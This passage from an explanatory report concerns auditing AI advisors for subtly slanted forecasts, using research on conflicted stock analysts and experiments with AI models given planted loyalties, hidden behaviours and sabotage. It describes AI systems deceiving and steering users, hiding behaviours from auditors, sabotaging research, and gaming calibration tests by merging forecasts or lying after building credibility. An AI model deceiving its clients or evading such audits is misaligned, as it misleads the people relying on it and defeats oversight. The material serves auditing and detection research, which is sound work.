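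A low forecast shortly before an earnings announcement can also please managers, who like to beat expectations, so it isn't necessarily the analyst's honest opinion. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who combined relatively high ratings with relatively low forecasts were less accurate about those companies but more likely to stay at the same firm or avoid demotion. An auditor therefore can't assume that the more accurate-looking part of the advice shows what the advisor believes, or that the advisor's employer will punish inaccuracy.

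Comparing an AI advisor's forecasts with its recommendations could still help in an audit. Suppose the advisor in the running example forecasts the same cost and the same chance of finishing on time for the company and its rival, but recommends the company's bid more often. The auditor can see the contradiction without waiting for the projects to finish, but would still need the 785 evenly matched pairs calculated earlier to detect a preference of 55% to 45%.

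The advisor could avoid the contradiction by slanting its forecasts to support its recommendations, but then the forecasts could be checked against outcomes. It could also justify the choice by something nobody measures, such as the quality of the company's management. A client can make that harder by asking for forecasts of everything that is supposed to matter to the decision.

### Comparison groups with conflicts of their own

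Comparing underwriters' analysts with other analysts measures only how much more one group exaggerates than the other. If both groups exaggerate by the same amount, the comparison will not detect it.

Affiliated and unaffiliated analysts probably share some exaggeration. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, note that a bank may want business from a company that isn't yet a client, so an analyst whom other studies count as unaffiliated might be trying to win the next offering. They also considered conflicts from other banking services, such as advice on mergers, which a study of underwriting alone would miss.

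Besides underwriting, trading commissions give brokerages a motive for optimism, because an optimistic report may persuade investors to buy. Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar (2019), in *Broker Trading Volume*, found that more optimistic earnings forecasts were associated with more trading through the analyst's brokerage, after controlling for the quality of the forecast and the analyst. More accurate forecasts were also associated with more trading, so the commercial incentives don't all favour exaggeration.

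This may be why a comparison between analysts showed so little bias in earnings forecasts, while the machine-learning benchmark described earlier showed that analysts as a whole were too optimistic. Comparing analysts with each other cancels out any optimism they share. An auditor who compares an AI advisor with another model has the same problem if the companies behind both models earn more when clients spend more.

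### Brokerage mergers and the effect of competition

An auditor can separate the effect of an incentive from the effect of selection only if something changes for reasons unrelated to the analysts' opinions. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) used mergers between brokerages as such a change. When two brokerages that cover the same company merge, they usually need only one analyst for it. For example, when Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody in 1994, the two firms covered 234 of the same stocks. Together they had employed 101 analysts, but the merged firm had 57.

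Hong and Kacperczyk studied 15 mergers between 1984 and 2005 that affected 948 stocks. They compared these stocks with others of similar size, valuation, past returns and analyst coverage. Their estimate is a difference in differences:

effect = (affected stocks after − affected stocks before) − (similar stocks after − similar stocks before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasts were too high by 2.70% of the share price for both groups before a merger. A year later, they are too high by 2.90% for the affected stocks and 2.77% for the others. The error grew by 0.20 percentage points in the first group and 0.07 in the second, so the effect is 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as an unexpected recession.

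The actual estimate was also 0.13 points, for a loss of about one analyst per stock. It was significant only at the 10% level, but the equivalent estimate using each stock's median forecast was 0.16 points, significant at the 5% level. Average bias rose relative to similar stocks after 12 of the 15 mergers.

Hong and Kacperczyk checked whether the result arose because the merged brokerages kept their more optimistic analysts. They excluded all analysts at the merging firms and looked only at analysts at competing firms, whose bias still rose by 0.11 points. These analysts had kept their jobs and were covering the same stocks, so the loss of a rival seems to have changed what they published.

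| Analysts covering the stock before the merger | Increase in average bias, as a share of the stock price |
|---|---|
| Five or fewer | 0.78 points |
| Six to 20 | 0.17 points |
| More than 20 | 0.03 points, not significant |

The effect was largest where analysts had few competitors. One possible reason is that bad news is harder for other analysts to ignore once an independent analyst publishes it. Hong and Kacperczyk give the example of Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst, who warned in a 2007 report that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its mortgage holdings. Analysts at other brokerages later reported the same problems.

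An ordinary regression would have shown little of this effect. Across companies, one fewer analyst was associated with at most 0.02 points more bias, and the relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. Analysts prefer to cover companies they like, so heavily covered stocks tend to have more optimistic analysts, which hides the effect of competition.

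The mergers show what happens when an analyst loses a competitor, not when a bank wins an underwriting contract, so they don't settle whether affiliated analysts inflate ratings deliberately or companies choose banks with optimistic analysts. But an auditor of AI could use the same method. If a developer signs a contract with a company on a known date, the auditor can compare the change in the advisor's errors about that company with the change for similar companies. This works only if the same model gave the advice before and after the contract, or if any update affected advice about all the companies equally.

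A client might also benefit from a second, independent advisor, which would give the auditor a basis for comparison even if it didn't make the first advisor more honest. Analysts may avoid exaggeration because a competitor could embarrass them, but an AI model might not respond to that threat.

### Why the bias was detectable

The economists had four advantages that an auditor of a single AI advisor may not have.

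| Advantage | Stock analysts | A single AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| A known conflict | Public records name each company's underwriters | The client may not know whom the advisor would favour |
| Several advisors on the same question | About 21 analysts for a typical company in the merger study | None, unless the client consults other models or people |
| Many records | Hundreds to thousands of ratings and forecasts | Often many in total, but perhaps few on the target |
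| Public outcomes | Earnings and share prices | Available for many public events, but not for most rejected options |

Knowing about the conflict of interest probably helped the economists most. They knew which companies each bank had underwritten, so they had only one target context to test. Otherwise, they would have had to search every combination of bank and company, and a gap of 2.3 standard errors would not have been statistically significant after correcting for so many tests.

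The number of competing analysts also mattered. Lin and McNichols could compare two analysts' opinions of the same company from nearly the same time, which removed most of the luck. A client with one AI advisor could make a similar comparison by asking other models the same questions, although the shared errors described earlier would limit it.

The economists had to combine records from many analysts because one person might rate only a few clients. They could show that underwriters' analysts were biased as a group, but not that a particular analyst was. An AI model can answer thousands of questions, so auditors may have enough evidence to judge a single AI advisor on its own record.

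Even with all these advantages, the studies reached different conclusions about the effect on investors' returns. Keane and Runkle also showed that, because forecasters' errors are correlated, a large number of forecasts can contain much less independent evidence than it appears to. AI auditors can expect similar arguments over methods when the bias is small.

### The altered ratings database

Every audit of this kind assumes that the record shows what the analyst said at the time. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) found that this wasn't true of the ratings in I/B/E/S, a commercial database many researchers used.

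Researchers compared seven copies of the historical ratings, obtained between 2000 and 2007. Ratings from past years should have been identical in each copy, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of matching records differed from one copy to the next. Some ratings had changed, some records had appeared or disappeared, and some no longer carried the analyst's name.

The changes were related to the analyst's reputation, the size and status of the brokerage, and how bold the rating was. They also altered research results, including estimates of how much an investor could have earned by following analysts' advice. This pattern doesn't prove that anyone changed the records to deceive researchers, since a faulty update could affect some brokerages more than others. But a researcher with only one copy of the records would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

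Three of the studies above did not depend on these ratings. Michaely and Womack used First Call, and Lin and McNichols got their ratings from the firm Research Holdings. Hong and Kacperczyk used I/B/E/S for earnings forecasts, but took actual earnings from another database because those in I/B/E/S tended to contain errors.

Michaely and Womack also tested whether their record was complete. They searched Investext, a separate archive of analysts' reports, for the 107 companies with buy ratings only from underwriters or only from other banks, and found just five missing ratings. An auditor of AI could similarly compare the advisor's log with copies of the advice in clients' emails or meeting papers.

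Someone can hide subtle shading by deleting very few records. In the simplest version of the running example, the company's 800 forecasts imply 440 events, but only about 400 happen. If 24 of the forecasts for events that did not happen were deleted, the typical result would no longer cross the 5% threshold. Those 24 records are 3% of the forecasts about the company and about 0.1% of the full log.

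The client should therefore store the advice when it arrives, somewhere the advisor and its developer cannot change it. A cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, held by a third party, would reveal later edits and deletions. It would not reveal advice that was never logged, so the client should also number the requests and check for gaps. The client should protect the context and outcomes in the same way, because changing the label that identifies a company could hide a target as effectively as deleting its forecasts.

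### Internal emails and the Global Settlement

Michaely and Womack could tell from the ratings and returns that underwriters' analysts were unusually favourable to clients, but not whether the analysts believed what they published. They therefore surveyed 26 investment professionals about the results. Twenty-three, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking, thought a conflict of interest explained the results better than sincere optimism did. The bankers answered against their own interests, but they were still giving opinions about other people's motives.

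Stronger evidence came from the banks' own emails. In 2002, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published messages in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged internet companies that they recommended to the public. The emails gave investigators some evidence of what the analysts believed (*b* in the formula for forecast error), which they could compare with the published advice. Share prices could not have shown the difference between the two directly.

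In April 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in the Global Settlement, without admitting or denying the allegations. They also had to separate research from investment banking, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, and give clients independent research.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic ratings afterwards became less common and more informative. A bank's relationship with a company no longer made its analysts more likely to rate the company optimistically, but they were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically. An auditor who checked only for too many "buy" ratings would have missed this remaining bias.

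The settlement may not explain all of this, because stock exchanges and regulators introduced new rules at about the same time, after a crash in technology shares. In *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) separated these effects by comparing banks that had signed the settlement with banks that had not. Bias fell substantially at the banks that had signed. At the others, which faced only the new industry rules, they found strong evidence of bias both before and after the rules changed.

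The settlement dealt with pressure from investment banking, but brokerages still had reasons to encourage trading. In 2019, Lehmer and colleagues reported an association between optimistic forecasts and trading volume, which suggests that an audit limited to underwriting would miss another possible source of bias.

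## Experiments with hidden biases planted in AI models

The bankers' emails let investigators compare what analysts believed with what they published. AI researchers can plant a hidden preference in a model and ask auditors to find it, so the researchers know the right answer from the start. In most of these experiments the auditors could question the model, which a client with only a log of past advice can't do.

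### Misleading advice to people

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early experiment on human decisions. Participants made fictional business decisions that involved more information than they could absorb without a model's help. Some models tried, with varying degrees of aggression, to steer them to the wrong decision without seeming suspicious, while a control model did not try to influence them. Participants then rated how suspicious the model's behaviour seemed.

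People who used the most aggressive model made the right decision less often, but they also became more suspicious. The subtler models had no statistically significant effect on decisions, but this doesn't show that subtle steering fails, because a small experiment could easily miss a small effect. Many participants noticed the sabotage or discovered it when they checked the model's work, while others seemed to accept the advice without question. Anthropic called the experiment small and artificial, and it demonstrated its tests on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than today's models.

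*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a much larger successor, covers nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed, compared with people who only read information cards. An auditor could also count such cues in a log, but an advisor can write 55% instead of 50% without using any.

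People may not notice even when advice is always wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants didn't learn the correct answers, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the one that had always been right 67%.

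Four conversations with feedback were enough to make people wary because the advisor had been wrong in all of them. Subtly biased forecasts, by contrast, would look wrong only slightly more often than honest ones.

### A secret loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular politician. The models encouraged users to act on their extreme views when doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. In new test conversations that met this condition, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

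The auditors had five "static" methods, which used prompts written in advance. These included asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its reply for it, and having it write the user's side of a conversation. Each method produced 30 completions per model at each level of knowledge. The last column of the table covers models whose training data contained only 3% to 12.5% planted examples.

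| What the auditors knew | Detection rate, main models | Detection rate, diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus when this loyalty appears | 0% | 0% |
| The same as the second row, plus whom the model favours | 0–17% | 0–3% |

A single result of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10%. But across all the methods and models in the first three rows, none of the 3,150 completions led to a detection. In the last row, only 29 of the 600 completions from the main models (about 5%) revealed the loyalty. The highest rate, 17%, was five completions out of 30. Each set of 30 came from ten prompts repeated three times, so it provided less evidence than 30 different prompts would have.

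Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that converses with a model and looks for bad behaviour. Petri couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from untrained ones until they gave it both the politician and the condition. With that information, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. However, the smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its audits, so a suspicious answer alone was weak evidence that a model had been trained to be loyal.

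Comparing politicians worked better. When the condition was fully known, the static methods drew loyal behaviour from the medium-sized model 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor of forecasts makes the same comparison between one company and its rivals.

Without a suspect, the auditor would have to repeat the test for every plausible combination of politician and condition. At 20 conversations per combination, 100 politicians and 50 conditions would take 100,000 conversations. Searching an existing log for an unknown target also requires more evidence than checking a known one, but the auditor can reuse the same records for every suspect.

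A log could have made this loyalty easier to find, because the behaviour was blatant when it appeared and the hard part was creating the conditions that triggered it. If a log contained three conversations that met the conditions, there would be a 97% chance that at least one showed the loyalty. With subtle shading, however, a log may contain hundreds of examples, none of them suspicious by itself.

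### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, using two methods to plant the behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess it. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

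The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a method that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
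| Chat and a helper that starts many replies for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that gives the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The honesty method often made models confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. The three helpers were the most useful tools overall, but they worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The average success rate across all tools was only 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

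One planted behaviour closely resembles sabotage that targets particular clients. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the agent had a tool that gets the model to write users' messages, the model wrote messages from invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model with this behaviour and 14 of 16 audits of another.

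An auditor with a log might find that behaviour without any clue from the model. If the log recorded each user's employer, the auditor could compare how often users from each employer received positive feedback. Without that field, the auditor would have to question the model under different identities.

These success rates can't be interpreted as a test's statistical power. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent had ten guesses, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

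### Auditing transcripts of research

Auditors may also struggle when they can see much more of the advisor's work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert play a dishonest AI researcher. The expert carried out ten new research projects honestly, then repeated them with sabotage intended to change the main conclusion, producing 10 honest transcripts and 12 sabotaged ones. The sabotage included poor experimental design, misleading reporting and errors in the code.

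Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, spending up to 90 minutes of active work on each. They received the final report, the code and a log of file changes and commands, along with two audits by an AI model. They could also run their own experiments. They then gave a probability that the researcher had sabotaged the project.

Shenoy and colleagues measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the auditor assigned a higher probability of sabotage in a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged transcript than in a randomly chosen audit of an honest one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The human auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance.

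The measure doesn't depend on the threshold for an accusation, but a client has to choose one. At a threshold of 54%, the auditors would have caught 51% of the sabotaged transcripts and wrongly accused 31% of the honest ones. Half the transcripts in the experiment were sabotaged. If only 1% had been, about 98% of the accusations at a similar threshold would have been false.

Finding out how the sabotage worked was even harder. The human auditors fully identified the method 17% of the time, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 methods. AI auditors probably did better, although they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the methods, while GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and fully identified 26%. The sample was small, so these advantages over people could be due to chance.

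Honest research also contains mistakes and odd choices, so a flaw in one transcript is weak evidence of intent. An error in one forecast is also weak evidence, but forecast errors are easy to average. In the running example, a test that used one outcome to tell a shaded forecast of 55% from an honest one would have an AUROC of only 0.525. Using the average error over a year's 800 forecasts to tell a shaded record from an honest one would raise the AUROC to about 0.98.

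### What wider access adds

Some biases are easier to find in the probabilities a model gives to possible next words than in the words it produces. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted a preference for owls in one model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. The models showed the preference when asked about animals or drinks, but it almost never appeared in their other answers.

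To expose the preference, the researchers attached a small trainable component to the base model from which the suspect model had been made. They trained this component to match the suspect model's word probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. It was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it learned mainly the strongest consistent one, which was the planted preference. The combined model showed that preference much more clearly, and auditing agents could question it in the usual way.

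| Planted preference and base model | Petri's detection rate, suspect model | Petri's detection rate, after the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Owls, Llama-3.2-3B | 37% | 70% |
| Fanta, Llama-3.2-3B | 33% | 100% |
| Owls, Qwen3-4B | 12% | 40% |
| Fanta, Qwen3-4B | 8% | 47% |

Larger components learned the preference about equally well but did not make it much easier to detect. According to Talaei and colleagues, the larger components had enough capacity to also copy the suspect's habit of hiding the preference. On the Llama model, the procedure also worked after further training on mathematics, and Petri found the owl preference in 28 of 30 audits.

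The procedure needs the suspect model's word probabilities and a copy of its base model, which clients of ordinary commercial advice services often won't have. The planted preferences were also strong. In one version, 94% of answers to questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" mentioned owls. Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that a faint enough bias may not show up, but argue that it would be unlikely to change the model's behaviour. That is less reassuring for forecasts, where a shift of 5 points can change a close decision.

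*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a related method, which looks for words that a trained model favours more than its base model does. The researchers applied it to a model with 52 planted false beliefs about the preferences of AI systems that grade answers, including that they reward recipes containing chocolate. The model had been further trained to hide these beliefs, but the method still picked out "chocolate", among other words.

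Access to the training data can also help. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning samples of their training conversations were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, they accounted for five of the seven conversations with the highest rating. At about 3%, they accounted for one of the three with the highest rating, which would still have given an investigator a lead.

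In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues described earlier, how much access helped depended on the question. Collecting more answers from a classifier usually reduced the error in the estimated gap between two groups by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing more of its internal workings reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it. Targeted shading is also a difference between two averages, which suggests that a longer record would help an auditor more than seeing the model's internal workings would.

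When a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to some other input, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, however many answers there were. Seeing the classifier's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and also seeing its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

Text alone was more informative for detecting lies told by language models. An auditing program scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000 labelled transcripts without internal access, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. But even a program with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from its training. A client is unlikely to have labelled examples of an advisor's lies, so 0.67 is probably the better guide.

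### Small biases in yes-or-no decisions

The biases in these experiments mostly produced obvious behaviour once the auditor found the right topic. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for much smaller effects. They asked seven models to decide on job applications, loans and university admissions, and tested whether irrelevant details changed the decisions. Their method works as follows:

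1. An AI model reads 30 applications and suggests characteristics that might influence a decision, such as gender or the formality of the writing.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, changing only that characteristic.
3. The model under audit decides on both versions. As in the name-swapping test described earlier, the auditor compares how often its decision changes in each direction, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of characteristics.
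4. The auditor drops any characteristic that the model often gives as a reason, because the aim is to find influences it doesn't mention.

The hidden biases found ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, in a test with 2,500 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion.

The pairing removes much of the noise because most decisions stay the same. The reported significance of the religion result implies that the decision changed in about 14% of pairs. At that rate, an auditor testing one suspected characteristic could detect a 5-point bias with about 440 pairs. Correcting for tests of 150 characteristics would raise the number to about 1,100.

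Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on planted biases. They told Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject loan applicants with a certain characteristic and to hide this in its reasoning. The method caught 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right every time. In the other six cases the statistical test also found an effect, but the last step wrongly classified the bias as disclosed.

These planted biases were far larger than a subtle slant in advice would be, because the model had instructions to always approve one group and reject the other. The study checked the method's accuracy only on these large biases. It also found small biases, but in cases where nobody knew the true bias. Like name-swapping, the method won't work on an existing log.

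### The missing test on a long forecast record

None of these studies planted a shift of a few points in a model's forecasts and then gave auditors a long record of forecasts and outcomes. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent starts with recorded observations of a model that may have a planted clinical bias, but only ten of them. Three show the bias, two show similar cases with the patient's demographic details changed, and five are ordinary questions. The agent then investigates further before deciding whether the model is biased. In the running example, by contrast, no single record shows the bias.

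Gao and colleagues came closer in method by running an orthogonality test on a language model's forecasts. But they were testing whether the model remembered outcomes, and they had not planted any bias in it.

The power figures for the running example therefore come from formulas that none of these studies checked against a model trained or told to shade. The formulas assume the advisor adds a steady 5 points. A real model might shade some forecasts by 15 points and leave others alone, which could keep the average the same but make individual forecasts look odd. The comparison between companies also assumes, as before, that honest errors are about the same for each.

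In a direct test, auditors would receive a mix of shaded and honest logs without being told which were which. Researchers would need about 60 shaded logs to estimate a detection rate near 80% to within 10 points. The logs would have to cover different events, or the same lucky or unlucky outcomes would affect all of them. With 800 questions about the company in each log, the test would need 48,000 resolved questions for the target context alone, all settled after the model's training data ended. Researchers could instead use simulated events with known probabilities, but they would then learn little about how a model's honest errors vary between real companies.

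## What a strategic advisor can hide from calibration tests

The earlier power calculations assume an advisor that adds 5 points to its forecasts whether or not anyone is checking. If an advisor knows how the client will test it, it can choose forecasts that pass. How much it can gain this way depends mainly on how much information it has that isn't in the client's log.

### Calibrated forecasts that mislead

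Suppose a client asks an advisor about 600 projects. Half are strong, with a 60% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. The advisor can tell them apart but the client can't. The client gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure, so it approves every project with a forecast of at least 50%. The advisor wants as many approvals as possible.

Honest forecasts would lead the client to approve the 300 strong projects. The advisor can get more approvals by giving the same forecast to all the strong projects and a third of the weak ones:

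| Projects | Number | Honest forecast | Published forecast | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 60% | 50% | 180 |
| Weak, merged with the strong | 100 | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| Other weak | 200 | 20% | 20% | 40 |

The client now approves 400 projects, or two-thirds of the total. About 200 of them succeed, which matches the 50% forecast, so the advisor passes the calibration test. It also passes the mean-error test and the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression.

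The client loses the whole benefit of the advice. With honest forecasts it would have had 180 successes and 120 failures. Now it has 200 of each, which is no better than rejecting every project.

The advisor can't get more than 400 projects approved and stay calibrated. Each strong project is 10 points above the 50% threshold and each weak one is 30 points below it, so it takes three strong projects to offset each weak one.

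*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) proves a general version of this result. In its model, the client takes forecasts at face value as long as past ones have been calibrated, and otherwise takes a default action that is bad for the advisor. A pattern of forecasts can pass this test in the long run if and only if it is a mean-preserving contraction of the honest forecasts. This means the advisor may merge cases that have different chances and report their average, which makes the forecasts less spread out but keeps their overall mean the same.

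To state this exactly, let a share λᵢ of the cases have the true chance *p*ᵢ, and suppose the advisor gives the forecast *q* to a fraction *G*ᵢ of them. Then *q* must satisfy:

*q* = Σ λᵢ*G*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ λᵢ*G*ᵢ

In the example, the merged forecast is (½ × ⅓ × 20% + ½ × 1 × 60%) / (½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1) = 50%. The condition is necessary because, over a long record, events that share a forecast happen about as often as the average of their true chances. It is sufficient because any forecast equal to that average will match how often the events happen. The theorem applies to infinitely long records of events whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time.

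Jain and Perchet give the example of a place where each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the previous day's. An honest forecaster gives rain an 80% chance after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who groups some days of both kinds together and says 60% or 40% can also pass the calibration test, even though these vaguer forecasts hide information. One who says 100% or 0% fails, because those forecasts exaggerate how certain the weather is.

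An advisor may be vague for reasons unrelated to favouring a company. In another of their examples, a financial app earns more when users spend more time on it, and users spend less time when its forecasts are precise. The app knows each day whether the market has a 95% or a 5% chance of being in a good state. Its best strategy is to publish forecasts of 85% and 15% instead. It does this by publishing the other kind's forecast on a ninth of the days of each kind.

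The theorem matters only if the advisor wants to pass the calibration test. In another version of *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet show that staying calibrated is the advisor's best strategy if the penalty for failing is at least as large as the most it could gain by misleading the client on a single decision. If the penalty is smaller, the advisor may prefer to lie openly and accept it.

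### What the advisor gains from the auditor's tolerance

Real audits have to allow some calibration error, because chance alone can make honest forecasts slightly miscalibrated. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, asked how an advisor could best use this allowance. They assumed the client trusts any advisor whose average calibration error across all its forecasts stays within a fixed limit.

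In the project example, a limit of 1 percentage point lets the advisor merge 120 weak projects, instead of 100, with the strong ones. The client approves 420 projects, of which about 204 succeed, so the forecast of 50% is only 1.4 points too high. By the earlier sample-size formula, an auditor would need about 9,600 forecasts of 50% to detect that gap with the usual 80% power.

Feng and Tang found that, when the advisor cares only about what the client does, its best forecasts are exactly calibrated in the middle of the scale but may be too high at the top and too low at the bottom. An auditor can't use this pattern to identify a dishonest advisor because, as Feng and Tang point out, ordinary neural networks often show similar errors at the extremes.

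They also give a fast method for calculating the best forecasts exactly, so the advisor can work out how to exploit the limit without much difficulty. A stricter limit doesn't always protect the client. In one of their examples, the client does better when it tolerates some error than when it demands perfect calibration, because the limit changes which forecasts the advisor sends.

### Variables that expose a merger

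If the log contains a variable that separates strong projects from weak ones, the auditor can use the orthogonality test to find the merger. Suppose the log records whether each project already has a paying customer, and all the strong projects have one but none of the weak ones do. Among projects with a forecast of 50%, those with a customer succeed 60% of the time and the others 20%. Roughly 50 such forecasts would be enough to detect a gap this large.

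The coarse rain forecasts would fail in the same way, because the log already contains the previous day's weather. When the forecaster says 60%, it rains 80% of the time after a wet day and 20% of the time after a dry one.

Without a variable of this kind, the 400 forecasts of 50% look exactly like those of an honest advisor that could not tell these 100 weak projects from the strong ones. Both advisors produce the same forecasts with the same chances of success, so a test that flags 5% of such honest advisors will flag the dishonest one 5% of the time, however many records it uses.

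Most real variables fall between these extremes. Suppose the log labels each project "promising" or "doubtful", and the label is right 70% of the time for both strong and weak projects. If the advisor ignores the label and chooses at random which weak projects to merge, then among projects forecast at 50%, those labelled promising will succeed 55% of the time and those labelled doubtful 42.5%. The auditor would need about 510 forecasts of 50% to find the merger.

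An advisor that knows the label can avoid even this by merging projects within each group separately, which keeps its forecasts calibrated for both promising and doubtful projects. The promising group has 210 strong projects, enough to get 70 weak ones approved, and the doubtful group has 90, enough to get 30 approved, so the advisor still gets all 100 weak projects approved.

| How often the label is right | Weak projects the advisor can get approved |
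|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100 |
| 75% | 100 |
| 90% | 40 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 100% | 0 |

A label restricts this advisor only if it is right more than 75% of the time. Several moderately good variables could together reach that accuracy if the auditor tests combinations of them. Feng and Tang expect their framework to extend to forecasts that must be calibrated within many groups, but leave the details to future work.

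The client could instead keep the label secret so that the advisor couldn't adjust its forecasts to pass the test. But then an honest advisor might also fail, because it lacked the information in the label. If the client shares the label, the advisor has no excuse for ignoring it, but it can adjust its forecasts to pass.

The same reasoning explains why a steady tilt towards one company is easier to catch. If the auditor checks that company's questions separately, the advisor can't raise the average forecast for them without becoming miscalibrated. It can only give the company's weak and strong projects the same forecast, which has no effect if they all have the same chance of success.

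### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

A forecaster that knows nothing about the events can pass a calibration test. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that this is possible for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts. The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict each forecast could prevent the event whenever the forecast was above 50% and make it happen otherwise.

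This weakness differs from merging because the forecaster pretends to have knowledge instead of hiding it. In the project example, an ignorant advisor could use the constant-forecast loophole and give every project a 40% chance, but the client would approve nothing. If the advisor gave 50% to 400 projects picked at random, only about 160 would succeed, and a long enough record would show that the forecasts were too high. To get two-thirds of the projects approved and stay calibrated, the advisor has to know which ones are strong.

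Jain and Perchet reach the same result more generally by comparing informed and ignorant advisors. When events follow a stable pattern, an ignorant advisor can learn the overall frequency and do as well as if it always forecast that number. An informed advisor can choose whichever merger suits it best. A more capable AI model could therefore steer its client more effectively without failing the test.

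### Comparing several advisors

A second advisor that can recognise weak projects would reveal the merger, but only if the auditor looks beyond the average difference between the two advisors' forecasts. Among the 400 projects with a forecast of 50%, the first advisor is 30 points too high on 100 and 10 points too low on 300. These differences average to zero, so the quick comparison with a reference forecaster, which needed only 32 forecasts to detect a steady tilt, would miss the merger.

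Comparing accuracy works better than testing calibration. Honest forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.20 across the 600 projects, while the merged ones score 0.22. The whole difference is in discrimination, which falls by half. Detecting this difference would take about 300 projects if the second advisor's forecasts were accurate. The encompassing regression described earlier would also favour the second advisor, with λ close to zero.

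Neither comparison works if the second advisor merges the same projects. Two copies of one model might do that without communicating, because they would reason the same way about which weak projects to promote. Advisors from different developers are less likely to do so, though a less knowledgeable one may be unable to tell which projects are weak. Even a clear difference between the two advisors shows only that the first one's forecasts left out useful information, which it may never have had.

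### Telling the truth until a lie pays

An advisor can also pass every test by being honest for a long time before it lies. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when that person would gain by using this credibility to deceive.

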